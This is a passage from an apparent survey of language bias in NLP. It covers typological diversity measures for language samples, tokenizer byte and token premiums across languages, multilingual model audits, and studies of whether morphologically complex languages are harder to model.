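Part of that gap may come from how the researchers defined bias. They instructed the model to accept a request for more languages as fair if the paper did not clearly limit its scope. An English study that never names its language has no stated limit, so a request for more languages counts as valid criticism of that study but as bias against a Korean one.

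### What "typologically diverse" means in practice

Some researchers test many languages, and they increasingly describe their selection as typologically diverse, which implies that the results should hold for many types of language. Ploeger, Poelman and colleagues (2024), in *What is "Typological Diversity" in NLP?*, searched the titles and abstracts of about 153,000 papers for such phrases and found 110 papers that made the claim. Four did not name their languages. The others used a median of 11 and together covered 315, of which 160 appeared only once. English was the most common, followed by German, Russian and Finnish. No language of the Americas appeared in more than ten papers.

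The 110 papers share no definition of diversity. Many give no justification, while others count language families or list a few structural traits. Language family is a poor substitute for structure. Ploeger and colleagues computed the average distance between the languages in each paper, once from family trees and once from the syntax columns in URIEL. The family distances were nearly all high, with a mean of 0.94. The syntactic distances were lower and more spread out, with a mean of 0.64. The paper with the lowest syntactic distance used English, French and Spanish.

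Two measures have been proposed for the typological diversity of a language sample. The mean pairwise syntactic distance is the average distance over all pairs of languages in the sample. A sample of *n* languages has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, so five languages give ten. Feature value inclusion is the share of each Grambank feature's possible values that occurs in the sample, averaged over all features.

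### Two samples of five languages

Three features are enough to show how the measures work:

| | Verb and object | Adposition | Adjective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Danish, Norwegian, Swedish, English | verb first | before noun | before noun |
| Spanish | verb first | before noun | after noun |
| Finnish | verb first | after noun | before noun |
| Japanese | object first | after noun | before noun |
| Persian | object first | before noun | after noun |

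URIEL's coding gives every language three 1s, so the cosine similarity of two languages is the number of values they share divided by three. The angular distance is 0 for languages that share all three values, 0.54 for two, 0.78 for one and 1 for none.

**Sample A** contains Danish, Norwegian, Swedish, English and Spanish. The first four are identical on these features, so the six pairs among them have a distance of 0. Each of the four pairs with Spanish has a distance of 0.54. The mean over all ten pairs is (4 × 0.54) / 10, or about 0.21. The sample contains one of two verb orders, one of two adposition orders and both adjective orders, so its feature value inclusion is (0.5 + 0.5 + 1) / 3, or 0.67.

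**Sample B** contains English, Spanish, Finnish, Japanese and Persian. Four pairs share two values, four share one, and two (Spanish and Japanese, Finnish and Persian) share none. The mean is (4 × 0.54 + 4 × 0.78 + 2 × 1) / 10, or about 0.73, and the feature value inclusion is 1. Both samples have five languages, but B is more than three times as spread out.

Real distances are less extreme because they are based on many more features. Ploeger and colleagues report a distance of 0.22 between Danish and Norwegian, 0.59 between Danish and Spanish, and 0.69 between Danish and Japanese.

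Adding Icelandic, which matches English on all three features, to sample B lowers the mean distance from 0.73 to 0.66, although researchers who test one more language have not learned less. Feature value inclusion stays at 1, but it would also stay at 1 if they added twenty such languages, so it does not show whether a sample is lopsided. Reporting both figures is more informative than reporting either alone. The question-answering dataset MKQA has 25 languages and a mean distance of 0.61, while the similar dataset TyDi QA has 11 languages and a mean of 0.67. MKQA's mean is lower because it includes groups of similar languages such as Swedish, Danish and Norwegian, but its feature value inclusion is higher, at 0.89 against 0.76.

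Both measures also depend on the databases, so they are least informative about the languages that linguists have described least. Ploeger and colleagues had to leave languages with very few recorded features out of the distance calculation, which affected 31 papers.

Researchers can also use distances to choose the sample. *A Principled Framework for Evaluating on Typologically Diverse Languages* (2024) describes two methods. MaxSum aims to maximize the total distance between the languages, while MaxMin aims to maximize the distance between the two closest languages. A sample can have a large total distance even if two of its languages are nearly identical, provided both are far from all the others. MaxMin avoids this. The closest languages in sample B are 0.54 apart, but adding Icelandic reduces the minimum distance to 0.

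### Why related languages add little evidence

A method that relies on some property of English can also do well on other languages that share the property. A word-based n-gram model that does well on English will probably do well on Danish, Norwegian and Swedish too, but those three successes would be little evidence that it works on Finnish. Bender accepts that success on a related language shows some ability to generalize, but says this evidence is weaker the more typological properties the languages share.

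Testing many similar languages also distorts average scores. Ploeger and colleagues grouped the languages in XTREME-R, a popular collection of multilingual tests that its creators describe as typologically diverse, by Dryer's classes of prefixing and suffixing languages. They found no strongly prefixing language. In its XNLI test, where a model judges whether one sentence follows from another, 12 of the 15 languages are strongly suffixing. The multilingual model mBERT averages 66.5 per cent over the 15 languages, but 60.2 per cent if each of the three types present counts equally.

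The same change lowers the XNLI average of mT5, a later Google model, by only about two points, and it raises the model's average on a few of the other tests. Equal weighting also makes a third of the XNLI score depend on Swahili, the only weakly prefixing language in the test. mBERT's low score on Swahili, 49.3 per cent, could come from the language's structure or from how little Swahili text the model trained on.

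## Audits of tokenizers and deployed models across languages

A language model works on numbers, so software must first turn text into a sequence of them. In most current systems, the UTF-8 encoding turns characters into bytes, and a tokenizer groups the bytes into tokens. These steps make the same message several times longer in some languages than in others, even though neither step contains any rules of English.

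### From characters to bytes to tokens

UTF-8, the usual way of storing text on computers, uses one byte for a plain Latin letter, two for an Arabic letter, and three for a Chinese character or a character of Devanagari, the script of Hindi. Readers of Hindi see three written units in नमस्ते (*namaste*, "hello"), for *na*, *ma* and *ste*. A computer stores six characters, because the vowel sign for *e* and the mark that joins *s* to *t* each count as one.

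| | "Hello" | Characters | Bytes | Bytes relative to English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | hello | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| Chinese | 你好 | 2 | 6 | 1.2 |
| Arabic | مرحبا | 5 | 10 | 2 |
| Hindi | नमस्ते | 6 | 18 | 3.6 |

The last column gives the byte premium, the number of bytes a language needs to express some content divided by the number English needs for the same content. One greeting is too short to give a reliable figure, so researchers compare translations of longer texts. *A Bit of a Problem* (2024) gives premiums for 1,155 languages. It also explains that bytes per character are a poor guide to the premium because, for example, Mandarin characters take three bytes each but a Mandarin text generally needs fewer characters than its English equivalent.

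The tokenizer then shortens these byte sequences. Most current tokenizers use byte-pair encoding (BPE). Training starts with a vocabulary of 256 tokens, one for each possible byte. The training program repeatedly merges the most frequent pair of adjacent tokens in the training text into a new token and adds it to the vocabulary, until the vocabulary reaches the size the developer chose, about 100,000 tokens for GPT-4 and 200,000 for GPT-4o.

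The word *hello* needs four merges to become one token, for example *he*, *ll*, *hell* and *hello*. नमस्ते needs thirteen. Its bytes, in the usual two-digit notation, are:

> E0 A4 A8 · E0 A4 AE · E0 A4 B8 · E0 A5 8D · E0 A4 A4 · E0 A5 87

Every character here starts with the bytes E0 A4 or E0 A5. Merging these two pairs shortens the word from 18 tokens to 12, but none of the 12 is a whole character. Six more merges complete the six characters, and another five join them into a single token.

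Hindi and English merges compete for places in the tokenizer's vocabulary, and the most frequent pairs get them. If 95 per cent of the training text is English and 5 per cent is Hindi, a Hindi pair has to be 19 times as common in the Hindi text as an English pair is in the English text to get the same place. Arimbur, Ghosh and Sam (2026), in *The Indic Token Tax in 2026*, found that GPT-4's tokenizer produces about one token per Devanagari character, which would make नमस्ते about six tokens, compared with one for *Hello*.

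### What longer sequences cost

The token premium is the number of tokens in a text divided by the number in its English version. Companies charge developers per token, so a premium of 2 doubles the bill if the price per token is fixed. Arimbur and colleagues estimate that a customer-service chatbot handling 100,000 chats a month with GPT-4o would cost 56,640 rupees in English and 102,829 in Marathi, a language of western India. The choice of model can affect cost more than the premium does, since the same English service would cost 16 times as much with GPT-4o as with a model from the Indian company Sarvam.

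A tokenization premium also reduces how much content fits in the context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once. Roy, Roy and Patel (2026) report in *Measuring the Tokenization Premium* that Bengali technical tutoring text takes 1.56 times as many GPT-4o tokens as English. A 128,000-token window therefore holds only as much of this content in Bengali as about 82,000 tokens would hold in English.

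Long conversations can widen the gap further. In *The Invisible Language Tax*, Serval (2026) simulated a program that adds the equivalent of 5,000 English tokens at every turn and resends the whole history. Google's price for Gemini 3.1 Pro doubles beyond 200,000 tokens. French, which takes 1.41 times as many tokens as English, reaches the higher price at turn 29, while English reaches it at turn 41. From turn 29 through turn 40, each French turn costs 2.8 times as much as the English one.

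Training also suffers, though less visibly. Shani, Reif and colleagues (2026), in *The Roots of Performance Disparity in Multilingual Language Models*, point out that if developers allot the same number of tokens or bytes to two languages, the model trains on less content in the one with the higher premium. A dataset with equal gigabytes of Hindi and English may therefore contain far less content in Hindi. *The Token Tax* (2025) estimates that a language needing twice as many tokens costs four times as much to train on, because a model compares each token with the others in its sequence. This probably overstates the cost, since developers usually cut training text into sequences of fixed length, so twice as many tokens take about twice the computation.

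### Audits since 2023

Petrov, La Malfa and colleagues (2023), in *Language Model Tokenizers Introduce Unfairness Between Languages*, compared 17 tokenizers and found that the same text could need up to 15 times as many tokens in one language as in another. Tokenizers trained for multilingual use also had large gaps.

Ahia, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Do All Languages Cost the Same?*, tested OpenAI's ChatGPT and the open model BLOOMZ on 22 languages. ChatGPT's tokenizer needed up to five times as many tokens for languages with their own scripts, such as Telugu and Georgian, as for languages in Latin script. At the time, ChatGPT accepted at most 4,096 tokens. Its answers improved in most languages when the prompt included solved examples, but in a summarization test most Telugu and Amharic prompts had no room for even one. Ahia and colleagues suspect that examples would have helped in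 these languages too. BLOOMZ gained nothing from examples in any language, so how much a language loses by not having room for them depends on the model.

Newer tokenizers have narrowed some of these gaps. Serval measured premiums on 1,997 sentences of English news and their professional translations, using tokenizers of models in use in 2026:

| | OpenAI | Llama 3 | Qwen3 | DeepSeek | Gemma 3 | Mistral |
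|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 1.36 | 1.58 | 1.56 | 1.55 | 1.41 | 1.31 |
| Chinese | 1.26 | 1.31 | 1.03 | 0.95 | 1.09 | 1.40 |
| Arabic | 1.43 | 1.73 | 1.66 | 1.70 | 1.52 | 1.30 |
| Catalan | 1.45 | 1.67 | 1.66 | 1.59 | 1.50 | 1.42 |
| Basque | 1.61 | 1.88 | 1.89 | 1.75 | 1.67 | 1.54 |
| Hindi | 1.61 | 2.63 | 4.56 | 2.90 | 1.34 | 1.84 |
| Khmer | 3.24 | 8.50 | 6.27 | 6.46 | 2.43 | 14.32 |

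The premium for Khmer, the language of Cambodia, varies more between tokenizers than premiums vary between most languages within one tokenizer. Because the language is the same in every column, most of the difference between 2.43 and 14.32 must come from the vocabularies.

Anthropic does not publish Claude's tokenizer, but it offers a service that counts tokens. On the tokenizer that Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5 and Fable 5.1 share, Serval measured premiums of 1.45 for French and 1.15 for Chinese. That tokenizer split the English text into 84,000 tokens, while the other tokenizers produced 52,000 to 54,000. A premium compares a language with English on the same tokenizer, so a low premium does not mean that a text takes few tokens.

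### Script, data and word structure

Some comparisons in these audits help separate the effects of script and grammar. Hindi and Urdu have nearly the same grammar, but Urdu uses the Arabic script. Sarvam-1's tokenizer has a premium of 1.14 for Hindi and 7.41 for Urdu, so grammar cannot explain the gap. Arimbur and colleagues also compared 10,000 Hindi strings from Wikipedia with versions that native speakers had written out in Latin letters. The Latin version needed 0.40 times as many tokens as the Devanagari one with GPT-4's tokenizer, 1.08 times as many with GPT-4o's and 1.76 times as many with Sarvam-1's. The words and their structure are identical in both versions, so the differences come from the script and how well each vocabulary covers it.

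Latin script alone does not remove the premium. Mizo, a language of north-eastern India written in Latin letters, needs about 1.8 to 2.1 times as many tokens as English on every tokenizer in the Indian audit. Serval tested the effect of training data by training tokenizers on French and English parliamentary text, keeping the vocabulary size and the amount of text constant. French had a premium of about 1.8 with no French in the mixture and 1.17 with 25 per cent French. Raising the share to 75 per cent reduced the French token count by only another 2.3 per cent and increased the English count by 3.8 per cent.

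Token counts differed between scripts even when Ahia and colleagues trained tokenizers on the same text translated into each language. They used one language for each script, so their experiment cannot show how much of the remaining difference comes from the script and how much from the language.

Word structure is the hardest of the three causes to isolate. In Serval's table, Basque, an agglutinative language, needs more tokens than Catalan with every tokenizer, although both are regional languages of Spain written in Latin letters. Basque's long words may be the reason, but Catalan also shares many stems with Spanish and French, so a tokenizer that has learned pieces of those languages can reuse them for Catalan, while Basque has no such relatives.

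Counting tokens per word can also exaggerate how many extra tokens a language needs when its words are complex. *The African Language Tax* (Somide, 2026) reports a median premium of 1.88 for African languages on GPT-5's tokenizer. The premium is 2.26 for Zulu, 7.36 for Amharic, and 8.92 for text in N'Ko, a West African script. These premiums compare tokens per word, although Somide interprets them as the extra tokens needed to express the same meaning. Suppose a tokenizer splits Finnish *talossa* ("in the house") into two tokens and keeps *in*, *the* and *house* whole. Finnish then has a premium of 2 because it has two tokens per word and English has one, even though Finnish uses two tokens for the phrase and English uses three. Zulu also often expresses in one word what English expresses in several, so its premium is probably too high.

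Counting per character distorts the comparison in another direction. Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený (2026) report in *M-GATE* that Chinese, Japanese and Korean cost 2.5 to 4.7 times as much per character as English, but warn that a Chinese character carries more information than a Latin letter. For the same content, Serval's Chinese premiums are between 0.95 and 1.40.

A low token count can be a sign of failure. Câmara (2026), in *Inherited Weights*, measured seven tokenizers on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights in 31 languages. The tokenizer of the Brazilian model Tucano replaces up to half of the text in non-Latin scripts with a token that means "unknown". This lowers the token count and makes the premium look excellent, but the model never receives the replaced text. Câmara therefore reports no premium in such cases.

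### Proposed repairs

The simplest repair is a larger vocabulary with more room for other languages. The Hindi premium fell from 4.78 with GPT-4's tokenizer to 1.57 with GPT-4o's, but the premium for Santali, a language of eastern India with its own script, rose from 12.76 to 13.72. *Parity-Aware Byte-Pair Encoding* (2025) proposes changing the merging rule to favour languages whose text is still poorly compressed. Such methods reduce differences in price and context length, but they cannot make up for a lack of training text.

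At a fixed vocabulary size, improving a tokenizer for one language also tends to make it worse for others. Serval built a French tokenizer with the same vocabulary size as Mistral's. It used 12.9 per cent fewer tokens than Mistral's for French news, but 30 per cent more for Spanish and 38 per cent more for German. Changing the tokenizer of a finished model is difficult too, because the model has to learn the new tokens. When Serval added 24,269 French tokens to Qwen3's vocabulary, the French premium fell only from 1.56 to 1.43.

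Byte-level models read bytes directly instead of using a tokenizer, so languages do not compete for vocabulary and no script is missing. The byte premium remains in full. For example, *hello* is 5 bytes long and नमस्ते is 18. Petrov and colleagues found that encoded lengths still differ more than fourfold between some languages in models that read bytes or characters.

MYTE, a third approach, replaces UTF-8 with an encoding that assigns byte codes to parts of words instead of single characters, which brings the lengths of encoded text in different scripts closer together. Shani and colleagues note that alternative encodings and byte-level models reduce such penalties but don't eliminate them. For example, neither resolves inconsistent spelling. People write the Hindi greeting as both नमस्ते and *namaste*, and a model that reads bytes receives two unrelated sequences for one word.

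Tokenizers can also take account of word structure, which ordinary BPE ignores. Arimbur and colleagues compared the cuts that nine tokenizers make inside Hindi and Marathi words with divisions that linguists had helped to make. No tokenizer made more than 35 per cent of its cuts at a boundary between meaningful parts, not even the Sarvam tokenizers, which need few tokens. According to Shani and colleagues, several studies found that cutting at those boundaries shrinks the gap between languages with simple words and those with complex words. This does not help languages whose problem is their script or a lack of text, and it requires word divisions, or a program that finds them, for each language.

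### Tests of what models can do

*TokEval* (2026), a collection of tokenizer tests for 31 languages and 11 scripts, warns that its fairness measures capture only the cost of tokenization, not differences in what models can do. Those differences have practical consequences in content moderation. *Lost in Translation* (Nicholas and Bhatia, 2023) reported that Meta was already using a multilingual model to detect harmful posts in over 100 languages, and Alphabet was using one to detect toxic comments in 18.

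Moskvina, Montero and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Large Language Models do not comprehend all natural languages*, tested comprehension in 12 languages. They started from 40 short English items. One of them states that "John deceived Mary and Lucy was deceived by Mary" and asks whether Mary deceived Lucy. Linguists adapted the items into 11 other languages. Each of 480 native speakers, 40 per language, answered every item three times in one word, and so did each model in 40 separate runs. The table gives the estimated percentage of correct answers for half of the languages:

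| | Native speakers | GPT-4o | Grok-3 | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 95 | 94 | 92 | 91 |
| Catalan | 94 | 92 | 87 | 77 |
| English | 94 | 82 | 91 | 75 |
| Turkish | 96 | 78 | 85 | 88 |
| Greek | 94 | 72 | 66 | 63 |
| Japanese | 98 | 59 | 59 | 51 |

None of the models, all of which now have successors, did best in English. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 do better in Catalan than in English, although Catalan has far less training text, so the ranking of languages does not follow the amount of text. Word structure does not predict the ranking either, since DeepSeek-V3 does better in agglutinative Turkish than in English. But every model scores lower in Catalan than in Spanish, which has largely the same script and grammar, so the amount of text probably does matter.

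Moskvina and colleagues also found that languages with vocabulary closer to Spanish scored higher. This result is weaker than it appears because they chose Spanish as the reference point after seeing that models did well in it, and languages similar to a high-scoring language are likely to score well too. Their statistical model also treats thousands of answers as separate evidence about language distance, although there are only 12 languages.

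A model may also know something in one language that it cannot express or retrieve in another. *The Masked Advantage* (Zhang, Fei and colleagues, 2026) tested about 80 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, in English and 13 other languages. It used general multiple-choice questions and questions about the culture of each language's region. Each question appeared in both English and the local language.

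Since cultural questions may simply be harder, Zhang and colleagues estimated the difficulty *b* of every question and the ability *θ* of every model for each type of question and language. The probability of a correct answer is 1 / (1 + exp(−(*θ* − *b*))), so a model whose ability equals the difficulty of a question has an even chance. They then subtracted the ability in English from the ability in the local language:

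| Languages, from least to most data | General questions | Cultural questions | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telugu, Nepali | −1.22 | −0.27 | 0.95 |
| Bengali, Greek | −0.95 | −0.26 | 0.70 |
| Hindi, Persian, Korean, Polish, Dutch | −0.76 | −0.07 | 0.68 |
| Arabic, Japanese, Chinese, French | −0.54 | +0.22 | 0.77 |

On general questions, every model did better in English than in the local language, for all 13 languages. The average gap was −0.79, which would lower a 70 per cent chance of a correct answer to about 51 per cent. On cultural questions the gap was much smaller, and in Chinese and French it favoured the local language. The difference in the last column was positive for 98 per cent of model and language combinations. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the models often have better access to local knowledge through the local language, but that their weaker command of the language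 hides this advantage.

Translation could produce part of the same pattern. The general questions came from a benchmark translated from English, and the cultural questions came from local sources that Claude Sonnet 4 translated into English. If questions are easier in their original wording, English has an advantage on the general questions and the local language has one on the cultural questions. Because these advantages run in opposite directions, subtracting one gap from the other adds them together. Native speakers checked the translations of the cultural questions, so the effect may be small, but the design cannot rule it out.

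The widest of the three tests is M-GATE, in which Burkert and colleagues had 53 models translate 100 English sentences into 29 languages and then back into English. Three of the smaller models then scored how much of the original meaning survived. On the 50 hardest sentences, the average was 0.88 out of 1 for German, 0.87 for French and 0.29 for Fijian. The scores closely followed the logarithm of each language's share of Common Crawl, a large public collection of web pages (*r* = 0.86). The correlation was about as strong within the Indo-European family (0.86) as outside it (0.84). The gap is shrinking. Low-resource languages averaged 0.33 in the earliest models and 0.51 in the latest, and the best recent models reach about 0.74.

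M-GATE also tests whether models can tell if a sentence is grammatical. Linguists wrote sentences for each language that test rules English lacks, such as the Finnish ending for "into". In one sentence, *Thaimaaseen* ("to Thailand") should be *Thaimaahan*, and three of five models missed the mistake. The best model scored 0.36, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Burkert and colleagues kept only the sentences that models misjudged most often, and the same models score 0.68 to 0.94 on ordinary sentences. Each language has its own sentences, so the scores cannot show which languages the models handle best.

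The translation scores can be compared across languages, but the causes of the differences are hard to separate. Fijian, Quechua and Guarani all use Latin letters and score about 0.3, so an unfamiliar script cannot be the main reason. All three have very little text on the web and differ greatly from English in structure. Maltese has almost as little web text but scores 0.74, perhaps because the European Union translates its documents into Maltese. Burkert and colleagues say they cannot tell from their test how much of a gap comes from the model and how much from a language's distance from English and its shortage of data.

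## Statistical studies of whether some languages are harder to model

Models score badly when they translate Fijian, which has little text on the web and also differs greatly from English, so the score alone cannot show which of these matters. Since 2018 several groups have tried to separate such causes statistically. They train or test models on comparable text in many languages, score each language, and look for properties of the languages that predict the scores. The groups have to account for other causes, such as the amount of training text, before attributing a gap in scores to a language's structure. They want to know whether some languages are intrinsically harder to model, or whether the gap would close if developers chose a different tokenizer, encoding or mixture of training data.

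### Comparable text and comparable scores

Most of the text in these studies comes from translations of the European Parliament's proceedings (the Europarl corpus, in 21 languages) and of the Bible. Since every version expresses the same content, differences in topic cannot explain why a model predicts one language worse than another.

The usual score is surprisal, the negative base-2 logarithm of the probability that a model gives a text. A sentence with a probability of 1/1,024 has a surprisal of 10 bits. Researchers often add up the bits for a whole sentence, because an average per letter depends on spelling. *Are All Languages Equally Hard to Language-Model?* (Cotterell, Mielke and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of Czech *puč* and German *Putsch*. If each word has a surprisal of 12 bits, that is 4 bits per letter in Czech and 2 in German. The paper therefore divides the bits for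 each sentence by the number of characters in its English translation, so the divisor is the same for every language.

The models also have to predict every character. A model that could replace rare words with an "unknown" token would avoid much of the difficulty in a language with many word forms.

### Ways to measure morphological complexity

The languages need numbers too. Some measures of morphological complexity come from texts and others from linguists' descriptions. The six phrases with *house* and *talo* in Bender's example are enough to work out four text-based ones:

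| | English | Finnish |
|---|---|---|
| Words in the text | 19 | 6 |
| Distinct words | 9 | 6 |
| Type-token ratio | 0.47 | 1 |
| Word entropy | 2.6 bits | 2.6 bits |
| Mean paradigm size | 1 | 6 |

The type-token ratio is the number of distinct words divided by the number of words. Word entropy is −Σ *p* log₂ *p*, where *p* is each word's share of the text, and it is high when many words are about equally common. Mean paradigm size is the number of word forms divided by the number of dictionary words they belong to. All six Finnish forms belong to *talo*. Six phrases are far too few to characterize a language, but they show that the measures can rank languages differently. Finnish is more complex by type-token ratio and paradigm size, but English has more distinct words, and entropy is nearly the same for both.

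The type-token ratio also falls as a text gets longer, because words recur, so researchers often compute it over a sliding window of, say, 500 words and average the results.

Some measures are based on descriptions of languages. One is counting complexity, the number of inflectional categories (such as the English third person singular present) that a language distinguishes. Others use the morphological features in WALS.

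### Four studies with conflicting results

Cotterell and colleagues trained two models on each of the 21 Europarl languages, an n-gram model that could spell out unknown words and a recurrent network that read one character at a time. Counting complexity, a measure of inflection, ranged from 6 for English to 198 for Finnish. Its rank correlation with the number of bits the recurrent network needed was 0.59, so languages with more inflection tended to be harder for that network to predict.

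Cotterell and colleagues then replaced every word with its dictionary form and trained again. The correlation vanished (−0.13). Finnish had needed 1.05 bits per English character and English 0.85, but with dictionary forms Finnish needed 0.79 and English 0.83. They concluded that inflection caused the differences.

The experiment doesn't show why inflection raises the number of bits needed to predict a text. Endings may add information that the other languages leave out, or they may be predictable in principle but not by the model. Removing them also removes information. Without its ending, Russian *koshku* no longer shows that the cat was bitten, so the text has less to predict. Cotterell and colleagues say they cannot separate these explanations.

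Gerz, Vulić and colleagues (2018) covered more types of language in *On the Relation between Linguistic Typology and (Limitations of) Multilingual Language Modeling*. They trained n-gram and neural models on 50 languages, which they sorted into isolating, fusional, agglutinative and introflexive (languages such as Arabic that change the vowels inside a word). Language type predicted performance, with models doing worse on agglutinative languages than on fusional ones, but the type-token ratio was the best predictor. The analysis did not account for differences in the amount of training text for each language.

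The next study came from the same group as the first and contradicted it. Mielke, Cotterell and colleagues (2019), in *What Kind of Language Is Hard to Language-Model?*, added 106 Bibles in 62 languages, for a total of 69 languages. Few Bibles contain exactly the same verses, so they selected a set that shared 25,996. They also wrote a formula that tolerates missing translations in the test data:

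> *y* = *n* · exp(*d*) · exp(*ε*)

Here *y* is the surprisal of one sentence in one language, *n* is the amount of information in the sentence regardless of language, *d* is the difficulty of the language, and *ε* is random variation. A sentence with *n* = 100 should have a surprisal of about 111 bits in a language with a difficulty of 0.1 and about 90 bits in one with a difficulty of −0.1. Fitting *n* and *d* together keeps a language from looking easy just because its hardest sentence is missing from the data.

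German was one of the hardest languages to model, and English and Lithuanian were the easiest. This ranking fits the earlier explanation badly, because Lithuanian has a counting complexity of 152 and German only 38. On Europarl, the correlation between difficulty and counting complexity fell to about 0.1, indistinguishable from zero. Finnish was much easier than in the earlier study, and Mielke and colleagues suspect that their models were better tuned and that a few outliers had produced the earlier result. Neither of the two WALS features they tested, whether a language mainly uses prefixes or suffixes and the order of subject, object and verb, made a significant difference. The average distance between a word and its head correlated with difficulty at about 0.5, but this was not significant after they corrected for running 28 tests.

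Simple counts predicted difficulty better. The number of distinct words in the Bible text was a very strong predictor for models that read BPE tokens, as was the length of the text in characters for models that read characters. Mielke and colleagues suggest that a Bible is too short for a model to learn all the units of a language with a large vocabulary. They also found that the number of distinct words correlates with counting complexity on Europarl (0.69), and admit that the original claim may be true after all.

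Among their eleven German Bibles, and likewise among their eleven French ones, difficulty had a standard deviation of about 0.05, against 0.076 across all 106 Bibles. Translation style thus accounts for a good deal of the variance, though less than half. They also tested whether translated text is easier to predict than original text. Original sentences looked slightly harder at first, but the models had trained mostly on translations, and the difference disappeared when the training text was half original and half translated.

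Park, Steimel and colleagues (2020), in *Morphology Matters*, set out to resolve the disagreement. They collected 145 Bibles in 92 languages and used all 12 features that WALS classes as morphological, filling many of the gaps from grammars. They added four measures from the texts: distinct words, type-token ratio, its moving average, and mean word length. Then they trained recurrent networks on the same text cut up in different ways. The table shows four words from the Turkish version of "And he killed James the brother of John with the sword":

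| Word | BPE | Morfessor | Linguists' rules, with Morfessor for unknown words |
|---|---|---|---|
| "John's" | Yuhan-nanın | Yuhanna-nın | Yuhanna-nın |
| "brother" | kardeşi | kardeş-i | kardeş-i |
| "with the sword" | kılıçla | kılıç-la | kılıç-la |
| "killed" | öldürdü | öldürdü | öl-dür-dü |

BPE keeps *kılıçla* whole, while the other methods separate *kılıç* "sword" from *-la* "with". Only the rules divide *öldürdü* "killed" into *öl* "die", *-dür* "cause to" and the past tense ending.

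With BPE segmentation, several measures of morphology were associated with higher surprisal. Morfessor weakened this association for more languages, and rule-based segmentation gave the best results in the languages that had rules. Park and colleagues conclude that morphology matters and that its effect depends on how the text is segmented.

Park and colleagues disagree with Mielke and colleagues partly over what the number of distinct words in a text measures. Mielke and colleagues treat it as a simple statistic of the text and conclude that morphology does not predict difficulty. Park and colleagues treat it as a measure of morphology, because texts in languages with many word forms contain more distinct words. They cite a comparison of 519 languages in which such counts correlated strongly with linguists' measures of morphology. The same correlation between distinct words and difficulty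 would therefore support either conclusion, depending on how the count is interpreted.

### Three explanations for the gap

Arnett and Bergen (2024), in *Why do language models perform worse for morphologically complex languages?*, first checked that the performance gap between agglutinative and fusional languages is real. They reanalysed the data of Gerz and colleagues, controlling for the amount of training text, and the effect of language type remained. It also appeared in the benchmark scores of five multilingual models, including BLOOM and Llama 2, and in the perplexities of 1,989 small models, each trained on one of 252 languages with matched numbers of tokens. Among the small models, the effect shrank greatly when they also controlled for language family, but it remained statistically significant (*p* = 0.02).

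They tested three explanations.

Tokenizers might cut agglutinative words in the wrong places. English *books* consists of *book* and *-s*, so the split *book* + *s* matches its structure and *boo* + *ks* does not. Arnett and Bergen built MorphScore, a test of words from 22 languages, half of them agglutinative and half fusional. Each word has one marked boundary, usually between stem and ending, and MorphScore is the share of these boundaries at which the tokenizer makes a cut. Words that the tokenizer keeps whole are excluded. Agglutinative languages scored 66.3 per cent and fusional ones 53.3, the opposite of what the hypothesis predicts. The scores did not correlate with perplexity.

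Tokenizers might also use their vocabulary less efficiently in agglutinative languages. Arnett and Bergen ran monolingual tokenizers on translations of the same text. Agglutinative languages needed 3.5 per cent more tokens, but token counts did not predict perplexity. Rényi entropy, which measures how evenly a tokenizer uses its vocabulary, differed between the groups and explained about 3 per cent of the variation in perplexity, while language type explained 10 per cent.

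The remaining explanation is that agglutinative languages get less training data than it seems, because of the byte premium. Arnett and Bergen tested this with Goldfish, a family of small monolingual models whose developers had scaled the training text by each language's premium. Perplexity averaged 143.62 for agglutinative languages and 132.63 for fusional ones, an 8 per cent difference that was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.077). (They print a test statistic of 1.180, which would give a *p* of about 0.24. A statistic of 1.780 would give 0.077, so 1.180 is probably a misprint.) They concluded that the gap disappears once the data are measured fairly, and that no language is harder to learn because of its morphological type.

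### Objections to the tests

Poelman, Bauwens and de Lhoneux (2025), in *Confounding Factors in Relating Model Performance to Morphology*, dispute this conclusion. A confounding factor is something that varies along with the suspected cause and could produce the effect by itself. They list six that any such study has to control:

| Factor | What they require | Arnett and Bergen's tests |
|---|---|---|
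| Languages | The same languages in every test | 22, 52 and 145 languages, with only three in all the tests |
| Grouping | Languages in one class that behave alike | English, a fusional language, has the second-highest MorphScore |
| Tokenization algorithm | Known algorithm and settings | One algorithm throughout, which follows English and Japanese word structure better than BPE does |
| Vocabulary and data size | A vocabulary in proportion to the text | 32,000 tokens in two tests, 50,000 in the other |
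| Corpus domain | Comparable text in each language | Training text that differs in content between languages |
| Performance indicator | A score with the same meaning in every language | Perplexities of different texts with different tokenizers |

They argue that because several of these changed at once, nobody can tell which change made the gap shrink. They did not run the experiment that would isolate the byte premium, which would train two models per language with the same tokenizer, architecture and test text, one on a fixed amount of data and the other on that amount multiplied by the premium.

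**Boundaries.** MorphScore tests only one boundary per word and doesn't penalize extra cuts. The Turkish word *arabaları*, for example, consists of *araba* "car", the plural *-lar* and the ending *-ı*:

| Split | MorphScore | Share of cuts that are correct | Share of boundaries found | F-score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gather/ed | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| g/a/t/h/e/r/e/d | 1 | 0.14 | 1 | 0.25 |
| araba/lar/ı | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
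| araba/ları | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.67 |
| arabalar/ı | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.67 |

A tokenizer that cuts *gathered* into single letters gets full marks. The last two splits each find one of the two boundaries and have the same F-score, but MorphScore rates one as perfect and the other as a failure. (Poelman and colleagues print 0.5 as the F-score of both, which is the share of boundaries found.)

The boundaries between endings may matter more for agglutinative languages, since their words have several endings and one misplaced cut can spoil the endings on both sides. Poelman and colleagues tested how well tokenizers find these boundaries in 13 languages, using words with at least three parts. In ten of the languages, the tokenizer found a smaller share of the boundaries between endings than of those between stem and ending. The Hungarian tokenizer found 71 per cent of the stem boundaries and 44 per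 cent of the boundaries between endings. When they scored all boundaries in all words, agglutinative languages did not do consistently better or worse than the others. Hungarian had the highest F-score and Finnish one of the lowest, and both are agglutinative.

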